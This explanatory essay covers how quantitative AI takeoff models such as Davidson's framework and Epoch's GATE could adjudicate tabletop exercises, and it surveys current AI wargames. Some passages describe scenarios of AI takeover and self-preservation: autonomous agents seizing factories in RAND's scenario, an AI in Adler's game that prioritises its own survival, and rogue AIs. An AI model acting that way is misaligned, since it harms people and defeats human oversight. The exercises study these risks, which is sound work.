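# Using quantitative AI takeoff and timeline models to adjudicate tabletop exercises

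## What adjudication is, and why AI progress is hard to adjudicate

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role-play in which players act for governments, companies or other actors and see the consequences of their choices turn by turn. Suppose that in an exercise about advanced AI, a team playing an AI company moves half of its research computers from building better models to safety work, while its closest rival carries on as before. The team asks how far behind that rival it will be in three months, and someone has to answer before play can continue.

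Working out that answer is called adjudication, which means deciding what happens in the game as a result of the players' moves. The adjudicator is the person or team that announces the result, and in a small exercise the same person often facilitates the discussion. A turn is one round of moves and results, and it stands for a stretch of game time, here three months. Designers can give part of the adjudicator's job to a quantitative model, which may be a lookup table, a spreadsheet or a full simulation of AI progress. The company's move is also plausible. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed incentives for companies to shift resources out of automated AI research once it crosses a danger threshold, and it suggests moving some of them to work that would make further automation safer.

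Most of the writing on adjudication comes from military wargaming, whose modern form the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces to Prussia in the 1820s. It can reasonably be applied to AI exercises. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as any representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions, without real-world risk, and respond to the consequences, and a race between two AI companies fits that definition. "Tabletop exercise" also has a narrower meaning. OpAnalytics, a website with background reading for wargaming courses, uses a definition from the US standards body NIST, in which staff sit in a room and talk through their roles in an emergency. That kind of exercise doesn't need an adjudicator, because the participants' choices don't have to affect what happens next.

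In games where players' choices affect what happens next, play runs in a loop. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016), an article in a US defence journal, describes the steps. Players study a situation, decide what future they want, choose a course of action and carry it out. The adjudicator weighs the opposing actions and the resources behind them, and the players then face a new situation. The adjudicator normally reports a tangible effect rather than judging the plan. For example, the adjudicator might tell the AI company that its rival is now six weeks ahead, and leave the players to argue over whether the safety work was worth the delay.

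### From free to rigid adjudication

Turnitsa sorts methods of adjudication by how much of the result comes from the referees and how much from a fixed game system. In free adjudication, the referees decide the outcome of the players' moves from their own expertise. For example, an adjudicator who knows the AI industry might think about the company's move for a minute and say "about six weeks". Referees can handle moves that no rule-writer foresaw, and they can explain what a result means instead of just reading out a score. However, free adjudication takes a lot of the referees' time and leaves the result open to their opinions and biases.

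In rigid adjudication, the game system determines the outcome and nobody overrides it. For example, the designer might write a table before the event in which a company that loses half its research computers advances at 70 per cent of its former speed. When that happens in the game, the adjudicator finds the row and announces a loss of about four weeks of progress over the three-month turn. Turnitsa rates this method as fast, provided that someone can enter the inputs and get the results within the time a live event allows.

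Semi-rigid adjudication lies between the two. The referees run the formal system first, and then, under the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, the adjudicator can modify or overrule the result. This gives the referees a data-driven starting point and lets a human handle unusual cases. But, as Turnitsa points out, the referees still need time to think, and they also have to enter data and wait for output.

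The players can also supply the judgement themselves. Turnitsa calls this open adjudication, and the Ministry of Defence calls it minimal or consensual. Its best-known form is the matrix game, invented by the game designer Chris Engle. One side gives reasons why its action should succeed, and the others give reasons why it should not. The referee then assigns a probability, and a dice roll decides the outcome. In the AI case, the rival's team might argue that half the computers means half the speed, and the company might reply that it still has its researchers, who can still have good ideas. This method is also slow, because everyone has to listen to the argument.

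Whether an adjudication system uses chance is separate from how formal it is. A deterministic system returns the expected result every time. In Turnitsa's example, a naval gun fires 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting, and the adjudicator scores 25 hits. A stochastic system draws the result at random from a range, so the same 100 rounds might score 19 hits in one run and 31 in another. A table or program for AI progress can be deterministic or stochastic.

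Computer-assisted adjudication, in which a program computes some results and a human decides how to use them, is semi-rigid. Turnitsa sketches a hybrid of this kind, in which referees could accept, modify or ignore a computed result. Even a paper planning table can replace the program, in what OpAnalytics calls a model-assisted game, because what matters is the division of labour. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that a plug-in model or spreadsheet pushes the adjudicator's decision towards a rigid outcome, even though it only informs that decision, and that a computerised simulation does so more strongly. A game designed to be semi-rigid can therefore be close to rigid in practice if the adjudicator never has the time or confidence to depart from the computed result.

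Both ends of this range rely on human judgement. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication in the US Naval War College's war gaming department. He argued that experts also apply rules, but that these are implicit and built from personal experience, so they vary a great deal from one expert to the next. At the other end, according to OpAnalytics' *Adjudication*, fixed numbers for a unit's strength shift some of the judgement from the adjudicator to the game designer. The free adjudicator's "six weeks" and the table's "70 per cent" are both opinions about how research depends on computers, the first formed during the game and the second some weeks before it. Designers sometimes move from expert judgement towards fixed rules as a game matures. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, an AI exercise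 with roots at a Cambridge research centre, began with an expert narrating the outcome of two-year turns, and its designers later codified the rules, which made play more consistent.

### What a result is for

According to OpAnalytics, adjudication has two purposes, the first of which is to give players a plausible outcome in time. How plausible it has to be depends on the players. Some groups accept anything reasonable, while others object to almost any departure from what they expected. NATO Allied Command Transformation emphasizes trust: players and sponsors have to believe the results, whatever method produced them. This is a lower standard than prediction. Burns and colleagues report that participants at the Naval War College forum agreed that adjudication should produce plausible outcomes rather than predictive ones, so that players can get on with their next plan. In the College's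 large games, a schedule of two moves a day leaves two hours for adjudication, and late results delay the next move.

The second purpose is to support analysis after the game. OpAnalytics notes that a replay shows how one particular game unfolded but leaves out the players' reasoning and the diagnostic records an analyst would need to trace a strange result to its source. For the AI company's move, a useful record would include the size of the shift, the assumed effect of computers on research speed, and the team's reason for the move. Without these, an analyst who sees that the rival won cannot tell whether its players chose well or the adjudicator was generous to them in the first turn.

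A method can serve one purpose and fail the other. A quick expert ruling may satisfy everyone at the table but leave almost nothing in the notes. A spreadsheet records every input entered into it, but not why the players made their moves.

### The units of AI progress

One thing to measure when judging how far behind the company is is training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training an AI model. A company that runs twice as many identical chips for the same number of weeks, with the same efficiency, uses twice as much.

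Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance developers get from each unit of training compute. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a company triples its training compute and doubles its efficiency, it has six times the effective compute, so its new model should perform roughly as well as one trained by the old methods with six times as much compute.

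These quantities grow by large factors, so people in the field usually measure their growth in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half of one is a factor of about 3.2, since 3.2 times 3.2 is roughly ten.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances with the help of AI than it would without it. At a multiplier of 3, a company makes as much progress in one month as it would in three months without AI. Some scenarios go much higher. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, notes that research in the scenario ends up about 2,500 times faster than without AI, or a decade of progress every day or so.

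With these terms, we can see that the company's question was ambiguous. Suppose the two companies start level, both with a multiplier of 3, and the one that moved its computers now advances at half speed, as the rival argued in the matrix game. After three months, the rival has made nine months' worth of unaided progress and the company four and a half, so the gap is four and a half months of unaided research. But the rival, at its present speed, covered that distance in six weeks. One adjudicator could announce "four and a half months behind" and another "six weeks behind" for the same state of the game, and players who hear the first figure may well panic.

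### Why AI progress is a special case

Military adjudicators can calibrate their judgements against evidence from weapons and past operations. According to Turnitsa, the tables of the Prussian Kriegsspiel gave the expected casualties from musket fire at a given range over a given time. Burns and colleagues record that Halsey Alfa, a modern Naval War College programme, builds its tables from real operations, exercises, weapons tests and intelligence assessments. Pellegrino, however, told the same forum that he doubted anyone could really say how to repel twenty bombers at sea, because today's officers practise in peacetime against a theory of war. Military adjudicators can still draw on weapons tests and past battles, but nobody can study a completed AI takeoff, in which AI systems speed up AI research and capability growth accelerates as a result.

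Forecasts do not settle how fast AI will progress, because they disagree so much. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares several forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. An aggregate of prediction platforms gave even odds by 2030, and the most bullish developers spoke of 2027 and 2028. Estimates of what happens afterwards have even wider ranges. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how much research separates an AI system that outdoes the best human AI researchers from one that is vastly better than them. Its central estimate is 19 years of work without AI help, with an 80 per cent interval of 2.3 to 380 years.

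Agreeing on what AI systems can do does not settle how much they would speed up AI progress. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, to suppose that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects. The median expert then gave a 20.5 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold, and the median superforecaster gave an 18 per cent chance. An adjudicator who rules that such systems triple the pace could be right, but the typical respondent thought this probably would not happen.

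Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the US research organisation CNA, argued at the 2022 forum that debate among the participants suits exploratory topics such as future technology, because no one knows the parameters (fixed numbers) that a model would need. This is a reasonable argument, but the expert who says "six weeks" also needs a view on those unknown quantities, and differs from the modeller mainly in not having written it down.

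The second difficulty is that effects compound from turn to turn. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models the loop at the centre of most takeoff stories, in which better AI supplies more research labour, that labour improves AI software, and the improved software supplies more labour again. Small differences between rulings grow in such a loop. In an invented example, two adjudicators both start a company at a multiplier of 1 and play three-month turns, but one raises the multiplier by 20 per cent each turn and the other by 50 per cent. After one turn, the first has given the company 3.6 months of unaided progress and the second 4.5, a difference that few people at the table would dispute. After four turns, the totals are about 19 and 37 months.

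An early ruling also affects what the players do next. If the company hears in the first turn that its safety work has delayed it by six weeks, it may move the computers back from safety work in the second. The team playing its government may step in, and the rival may decide that it can be more cautious too. In each case, the players are reacting to the adjudicator's number. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can turn into a "dominant player", and a person who sets the growth rate of AI in turn one is already close to becoming one unintentionally.

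Turnitsa thinks a bad ruling is easy to fix in a tabletop wargame, because the group can count back a few turns, reset the pieces and play on. OpAnalytics is much less hopeful. Software may have no way to reset the game clock, the timetable rarely has room for a second attempt, and players cannot forget what happened in the first one. A player whose boldness went badly will probably play more cautiously the next time. OpAnalytics's view looks closer to the truth for an AI exercise that has already run several turns on a disputed growth rate, since almost everything in the game depends on that rate.

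Designers therefore have reason to choose the method carefully, and they can judge it by four qualities. Reproducibility means that the same recorded moves and settings give the same result when someone reruns the computation. Transparency means that players can see how a result came about and which assumptions it depends on. Speed is the time between the players' last move and the announcement of the result. Contestability means that players can, in practice, question a result during play and have it changed for a good reason.

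## How current AI exercises decide what the AI systems can do

Few organisers of AI exercises use a quantitative model to decide anything during play. Most set the level of AI capability in the scenario beforehand or leave it to a facilitator. Some have used dice or a language model instead. These methods differ in how much a player's move can change what the AI systems can do, and in how much calculation goes into that change.

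### Capability written into the scenario

In the most tightly scripted exercises, nothing the players do affects the AI. RAND, a US research organisation, runs two-hour exercises in which 10 to 16 players respond to an AI crisis, often as advisers to the US president. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that technology and geopolitics have otherwise barely changed. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and have since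 spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories.

RAND's designers wrote both turns in advance, so groups meet the same agents in the second turn whether they wanted to isolate data centres or retaliate against China in the first. This suits RAND's purpose of finding out what officials would want to know and have ready in such a crisis. If every group faced a different AI, the designers would struggle to tell whether two groups disagreed because of their members or because of the AI. They made small changes between runs, but only to sharpen the discussion.

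A script also leaves some of the players' questions unanswered. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, summarise six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second turn, a US company asks for government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. Players debated whether the technical claims were true, what was holding the AI companies back, and how much time the government had to act. Many of them recommended more investment, looser energy rules or access to government data. But the exercise ends after the second turn, so nobody has to work out how much these measures would speed up the companies.

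### A path taken from a forecast

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote AI 2027, runs a longer game in which AI capability keeps rising. Its *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which the team has run more than 30 times. The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that programs better than the best human programmers. China has stolen the system's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and is running its own copy.

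The organisers start there because they consider it the last point in their scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before then, as is security good enough to keep China out. Afterwards, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. This is a sensible place to start a game about decisions, but the players spend all four hours in the part of the scenario that the organisers trust least.

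*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is Steven Adler's account of playing the AI in an exercise with about a dozen participants. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI's capabilities grew at the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. A dice roll determined the AI's goals. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The game therefore randomized the AI's values but fixed the speed of its progress, although that speed is also uncertain.

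Some detail on the bookkeeping comes from *Scaling wargaming for global catastrophic risks with AI*, a January 2025 post by members of Sentinel, a group that prepares for global emergencies. The post relays Eli Lifland's account of exercises that "his team has run", without naming the team. Lifland is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, so the post almost certainly describes an early version of the same game, from before the team published AI 2027.

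At that time the organisers kept one graph of the best internal AI at each project, along with any rogue AIs. For simplicity, they left out the best AI that each company had released to the public, the size and purpose of private deployments, and how each project was using its compute. Later versions may track more. The facilitator can see from the graph who is ahead, which is what most players need to know. But if the company from the opening example moves half of its research computers to safety work, the organisers have no compute figure to adjust, so the facilitator has to judge by eye how much flatter the company's line should become.

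Players can still make AI progress depart from the forecast. The AI Futures Project reports that most games end with superintelligence, which implies that some do not. The forecast sets the pace of progress if nobody interferes, and a person judges how much the players' interference changes it.

Lifland also told Sentinel that it took effort to vary the takeoff speed, the starting situation or the odds that the AI behaves well, and that the rules and printouts had taken about a month of total work. A takeoff model could make such changes easier even if nobody used it during the event. The organisers could change one parameter, print a slower path and run the same game with it the next day.

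### Dice, talent and a technology tree

In Intelligence Rising, technological progress depends on how players spend their resources. The exercise originally relied on narration, and its designers later codified the rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes both stages. For the exercise's first two years, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they liked. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years, and the facilitator decided the results, sometimes with a random number generator. In one game, players took the roles of the presidents of the US, China and the EU. It ended in 2035 with artificial general intelligence, a Chinese city planned for Mars and unemployment at 17.1 per cent. The facilitator determined the technological progress and presumably the unemployment figure.

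After each game, the organisers revealed what they had kept hidden and asked players to record any disagreement with how actions had turned out. They saw this as a way to challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge, although the feedback came too late to change the game.

The second version gave AI research its own rules. Eight players led two governments, the US and China, and two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. A technology tree set out the possible advances and which ones a team had to finish before starting others. Each turn, a team divided a limited supply of AI "talent" between research, which unlocked technologies, and development, which turned them into products and capabilities. It could do either in public or in secret. The team then rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project.

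The dice are a simple model of research. Suppose, for illustration, that a company rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project, and the project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. With four units, the chance of success each turn is 52 per cent. Moving two of them to safety work lowers it to 31 per cent, while adding four instead raises it to 77 per cent. The chance of success therefore changes less than proportionally with staff. A designer may choose this rule because it is quick and easy to explain, but it is still an assumption about how research responds to effort.

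The tree is also an assumption. It fixes the order of discoveries, so a team with a brilliant idea cannot skip a step unless the facilitator sets the rules aside. The 2020 rules also leave out most of the feedback from AI to AI research. Talent means people, whom players can attract or poach. A company with much better AI rolls the same number of dice as before, unless a product brings in more talent. This simplification is reasonable for a game about the next few years of competition between states, but it would miss the acceleration that a takeoff model tries to capture.

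Results from the tree strongly affect the rest of the game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. A few unlucky rolls could therefore lead to a war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years and lists the destabilising effect of races among its main findings. The game usually has four teams and takes four to five hours, but the designers have kept changing it. There is now a two-lane version, and CSER counts five versions in all, including an online role-play and an educational board game.

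### A capability sheet and a gamemaster

METR instead fixed the AI's capability in its game and asked how much faster people would work with it. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, ran the two-hour exercise and wrote it up in March 2026. One manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities, but pretended to have AI systems with a time horizon of about 200 hours. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best systems then available had a horizon of about 12 hours, and everyone else in the imagined world still had only those.

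Before play began, Kwa wrote down what the AI could do. On tasks with easily checked results, it would succeed half the time if the task took a person 200 hours, and 80 per cent of the time if it took 40 hours. It worked twice as fast as a leading model of the day in its fast mode. It could write as well as an entry-level METR employee if it had the relevant background. For work that is harder to check, such as choosing a research question, Kwa set no odds in advance and instead decided how well the AI had done.

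Each turn covered half a working day and took 15 minutes, five for a meeting and ten to simulate about five hours of work. The players filled in a shared spreadsheet in parallel, hour by hour, with their own actions and their agents' actions, and consulted Kwa when they needed a ruling. They completed two simulated days. Most players then estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with the AI of February 2026, doing one to two weeks of work in two days.

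From the lower figure, Kwa worked out a rough relation between time horizon and speed-up. The imagined AI had about 17 times the time horizon of the real one, and it made the team three times as fast. If speed-up grows as a power of time horizon, the exponent has to satisfy 17^x = 3, which gives x ≈ 0.39. In symbols,

speed-up ∝ (time horizon)^0.39

Under this relation, an AI with ten times the time horizon makes the team about 2.5 times as fast. A modeller could use the relation to turn a forecast of time horizons, which METR measures, into a forecast of research speed, which is much harder to measure.

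The exponent is sensitive to the estimated speed-up. If the team had become five times as fast, the top of the range, the exponent would be 0.57 and a tenfold longer horizon would make it about 3.7 times as fast. After two tenfold increases, the two exponents give speed-ups of about 6 and 14. A single comparison also can't establish that the relationship is a power law. Kwa warned that the players may have been too optimistic about how much they would get done, and that the result would differ between teams. He put more weight on what the game had shown about bottlenecks. He imagined a future project that would take six weeks but need only about eight hours of agents' work, apart from running the tests. The rest of the time would go on experiments, data from human participants, and feedback.

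The baseline is also easy to get wrong. The players compared themselves with a team using early 2026 AI, but a progress multiplier is measured against having no AI. If early 2026 systems already made METR's staff 1.5 times as fast, a further threefold speed-up would mean a multiplier of 4.5. METR's staff also evaluate AI systems rather than build them, and the two kinds of work may speed up by different amounts. Kwa suggested a version of the game about AI research and development, which could inform timeline and takeoff models.

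That would be useful evidence, but a designer who then used the model to adjudicate another exercise would have to remember where the number came from. Players in the second game would see a computed result based partly on guesses made by players in the first.

### Language models as game masters

Some designers have replaced the human referee with a language model. In Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, five teams play the US, China, two AI companies and a coalition of European and allied governments, in a world inspired by AI 2027. The game has six rounds, each covering about six months. Each round, every team secretly submits one to three actions in ordinary language. The AI game master reads all five sets together, narrates what happens and updates each team's four private scores, which run from 0 to 100.

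One of the scores for OpenBrain, the leading AI company, is its "Capability Lead". Contrary Research's *OpenBrain* briefing sets it at 80 and lists investment in compute as one of the things that affect it. If the team moved half of its computers to safety work, it might see "-8" on its screen after the round. The rules give no formula that connects the move to the eight points, and a score of 72 doesn't correspond to any amount of effective compute or any number of months behind a rival, so the team can't check whether the drop is the right size.

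Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, explain how this kind of adjudication works in Snow Globe, a program they built at IQT Labs. The program gives a language model every player's plan and the history of the game, with an instruction to combine the plans into one account of the next month, or whatever period the turn covers. The designers also wanted events that no player had ordered, such as civil unrest, which they got by adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences." When the results were poor, the model had usually repeated itself from one move to the next or invented plans that the players had never made.

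Snow Globe's output is deliberately random, and Hogan and Brennen used the variation between runs to test whether results responded sensibly to the players. They simulated a crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one run when both leaders wanted to avoid war at all costs, in four when one of them would accept war, and in 14 when both would. Hogan and Brennen caution against taking the raw frequencies too seriously. The outcomes moved in the right direction, which is the least that players can expect of an adjudicator, but the test can't show whether they moved by the right amount. A designer of an AI exercise could run a similar check by submitting the company's move 20 times and recording how far behind the company falls each time.

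Speed is a large part of the appeal of language models. Hogan and Brennen also automated a tabletop exercise about AI incidents, using a language model in place of the players. The program finished in under a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, reports that a few of the college's seminars tried language models in the 2026 academic year to speed up adjudication, after earlier games with strict rules had produced mixed results. According to Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, the CIA has worked with In-Q-Tel, the organisation behind IQT Labs, on research into how people and conversational AI can work together.

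Sentinel's own tool, grim, breaks the ruling into two steps. Players type their actions into a chat. A language model, the "Forecaster", lists possible outcomes and gives each a weight, and the program draws one of them at random. A second language model, the "Game Master", then turns the result into a story. Rulings are easier to check this way because people can read and dispute the numerical weights, although these are still the language model's subjective estimates. Players can also tell grim to treat a statement as true within the scenario, so an organiser could in principle enter a capability figure from a takeoff model that way.

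Some designers have also automated the players. In *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek take yearly turns, each playing the company that developed it. A three-tier jury judges their behaviour and updates the simulated world.

All of this would be called free adjudication if a human referee did it. The language model was probably trained on AI 2027 and much of the debate about it, and its rulings may well resemble those forecasts. But none of these tools calculates AI progress from an explicit model. An organiser who thinks AI advanced too quickly in the last game has no growth rate to look up and lower, but can ask for slower progress in the instructions and see how the language model's rulings change.

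### A takeoff model run on the players' choices

There appears to be no published account of a tabletop exercise in which a takeoff model recalculates AI capability from the players' choices during play. Someone may have run one, since many of these exercises are private.

The closest published case is *RSI Simulator*, a game from the investment firm Paradigm. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind a takeoff. Unlike the other exercises, the game calculates AI progress, using economic models of that loop. Paradigm concludes from these models that an AI better than any human researcher would still be limited by the compute and data available for its experiments, and that progress could speed up for a while and then stop well short of any physical limit. It also notes that the predictions depend on the parameters. However, the simulator seems to be designed for one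 person at a computer, with no facilitator or rival teams.

The AI Futures Project may be in the best position to combine tabletop exercises with takeoff models. In 2025 it was looking for a developer to build an online version of its exercise, which it hoped millions of people would eventually play, with language models filling any empty roles. It planned to build on the AI 2027 scenario and the research behind it, and did not mention running a takeoff model on the players' moves. It has since published such a model, the AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model. To use it in the exercise, the team would need to translate moves such as "we're moving half our computers to safety work" into changed model inputs and get a result before the next 30-minute round begins.

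## What takeoff and timeline models compute

To enter a company's move into a takeoff model, a designer has to know which numbers the user supplies and which the model calculates. The supplied numbers are inputs, such as the number of chips a company owns. State variables are the numbers the model carries from one step to the next, and an update rule is the equation that changes them at each step. The outputs are whatever the user reads off afterwards, such as a date or a graph.

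A timeline model can be small enough to work out on a phone. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project describe one in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It estimates when the leading AI company will have an Automated Coder, AI so useful that the company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. The state variable is coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes those engineers. The three forecasters subtract one from it, so that zero means no help at all, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady pace:

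months to go = d × log₂[(U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

Here d is the doubling time in months, U_now is the uplift today, and U_target is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo estimates a doubling time of five months, an uplift of 2 today and a target of 20. The uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in the spring of 2028.

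This is a good forecast, but it is almost useless for adjudication. If a team moves half of its research computers to safety work, nothing in the formula changes, because companies don't set any of the three numbers. Takeoff models are larger mainly because they break progress down into things that people fund, staff or switch off.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

Tom Davidson built the first of these models in wide use while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100 per cent, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson calls the speed of that change the takeoff speed.

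The model needs a training requirement, which is the effective compute that would be enough to train AI able to do every cognitive task. Davidson took his method from Biological Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy report that estimated the requirement by comparison with the human brain. He also needs a figure for how much less effective compute would do for the first 20 per cent. Between these two points, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute:

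E = C × S

f = F(E), where F(E₂₀) = 0.2 and F(E₁₀₀) = 1

E is effective compute, C is training compute, and S is algorithmic efficiency, called software efficiency in these models. The share of tasks AI can do is f, and F is the rising curve that relates f to E. E₂₀ and E₁₀₀ are the amounts of effective compute at which AI can do 20 and 100 per cent of tasks. If E₁₀₀ were 10,000 times E₂₀, the gap would be four orders of magnitude, and effective compute growing steadily by one order of magnitude a year would cross it in four years.

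Growth doesn't stay steady, though, because AI takes over part of the work of improving AI. Suppose software research consists of many equally large tasks, all of them essential, and AI does its share instantly and without using compute. When AI takes over a share f of the tasks, the human researchers move to the remaining ones, and research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is 1.25 times as fast at 20 per cent automation, twice as fast at 50 per cent and ten times as fast at 90 per cent, so most of the acceleration comes late. The acceleration is less extreme in Davidson's model, because running the AI uses compute and the researchers also need compute for their experiments.

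At each step, the model takes the current effective compute, finds the share of tasks that AI can do, and calculates how much research this makes possible. More research raises software efficiency, so the same chips train a better system. It also improves hardware, so each dollar buys more computing power. As AI becomes more valuable, investors put more money into it, which raises effective compute again. The state variables are software efficiency, hardware efficiency, spending and the stock of compute. The main outputs are the path of effective compute and the dates at which the share of tasks AI can do reaches 20 and 100 per cent.

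With Davidson's own settings, that interval lasts about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A group playing three-month turns would need twelve turns to cover those three years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wrote the model's code. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can enter other settings and see the results.

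A reviewer of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's post about the draft, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". The two models below have since replaced it for most purposes. Its original settings put AGI in 2040, and both compute and algorithms have improved faster than those settings implied, so a designer who uses it today should at least update the starting values.

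### When software progress accelerates or fades

Davidson's model and both of its successors treat research in nearly the same way, with an equation that economists use for growth driven by new ideas. For software, it is

(dS/dt) / S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, S, at time t. I is the research input, which may be money or labour, and θ (theta) sets the overall scale. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the input raises it by only 41 per cent, because people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

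Suppose that AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so I rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − φ), so it rises over time if λ is larger than φ and falls if λ is smaller. Modellers usually write this condition with the ratio r = λ/φ. Forethought states that progress accelerates if and only if r is greater than 1.

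The pace of software progress depends heavily on r. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, so the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months. After five three-month turns of a game, software is almost 16 times as efficient as at the start if r is 2, but less than four times as efficient if r is 0.5.

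Forethought's model also has a ceiling on how efficient software can become, so progress eventually stops accelerating and slows as software approaches that ceiling.

Players cannot choose the value of r, since it depends on how research works, but it strongly affects what their decisions about chips achieve. Suppose the governments in a game agree to freeze the world's stock of chips after AI has taken over AI research. If r is above 1, software progress keeps accelerating on the chips that companies already have. If r is below 1, progress fades and the treaty largely achieves its aim. The designer determines which of these happens by setting r before the game starts.

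### An economy that chooses how much to invest

Spending follows a rule in Davidson's model, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) determines spending within a simulated economy. *GATE* has three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated work, and the third combines that work with human labour and capital to produce economic output. Some of that output is then reinvested in AI.

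An imaginary social planner divides the economy's output among consumption, investment in AI and other investment to maximize the total value of consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. The state variables are the stock of computing power, hardware and software efficiency, the size of the largest training run, and the economy's other capital.

Epoch AI starts from the price of an actual chip. An NVIDIA H100 costs about $30,000 and can perform roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, where a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation. A player who spends $30 billion at that price gets a million chips and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. In practice the player would get less, because large clusters also need cooling, power and fast connections. GATE adds a further cost that rises steeply with the scale of the world's purchases, since chip factories can't expand overnight. Leaving these extra costs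 aside, the price of effective compute is

1 / (H × S)

where H is the number of FLOP a year that one dollar of hardware provides, and S is how many effective FLOP each of them is worth. Both H and S improve through research, following the equation above, each with its own values of θ, φ and λ.

A better algorithm makes every chip a company already owns more productive, while a better chip design helps only when the company buys new chips. If export controls cut off a team's supply of chips, the team can still benefit from its own software research but not from hardware advances, and its old chips gradually wear out.

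Effective compute has two main uses. Training produces a system, and inference is the running of that system once it exists. GATE tracks training with a very simple rule:

dC_T/dt = D

C_T is the effective compute in the largest training run, and D is the effective compute going into training at that moment. The largest run therefore grows continuously. Epoch AI defends this by arguing that training budgets grow so quickly that the latest additions make up most of the total. That seems fine over decades, but a game in three-month turns would have no launch days, which players tend to remember.

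A team can also get more out of a system by letting it work longer on each problem:

C_total = C_T × ι^(1/m)

Here ι (iota) is how many times more inference compute the system may use, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that can replace one of training. Epoch AI estimates that m is between 1 and 2. In its example, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP with a hundredfold increase in inference and m = 2 performs like a run of 10³¹ FLOP. A team that has lost a bidding war for chips could therefore try using more inference compute instead. But most single techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude, and past a certain difficulty only a larger training run will work.

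More training mainly lets AI do more kinds of work, and more inference mainly lets more copies of it work at once. GATE's outputs include economic growth, investment, consumption and the share of tasks automated, which would be useful to someone playing a finance minister. But GATE models only two extremes for unemployment, in which displaced workers either all move to tasks that AI cannot yet do or all leave the labour force for good.

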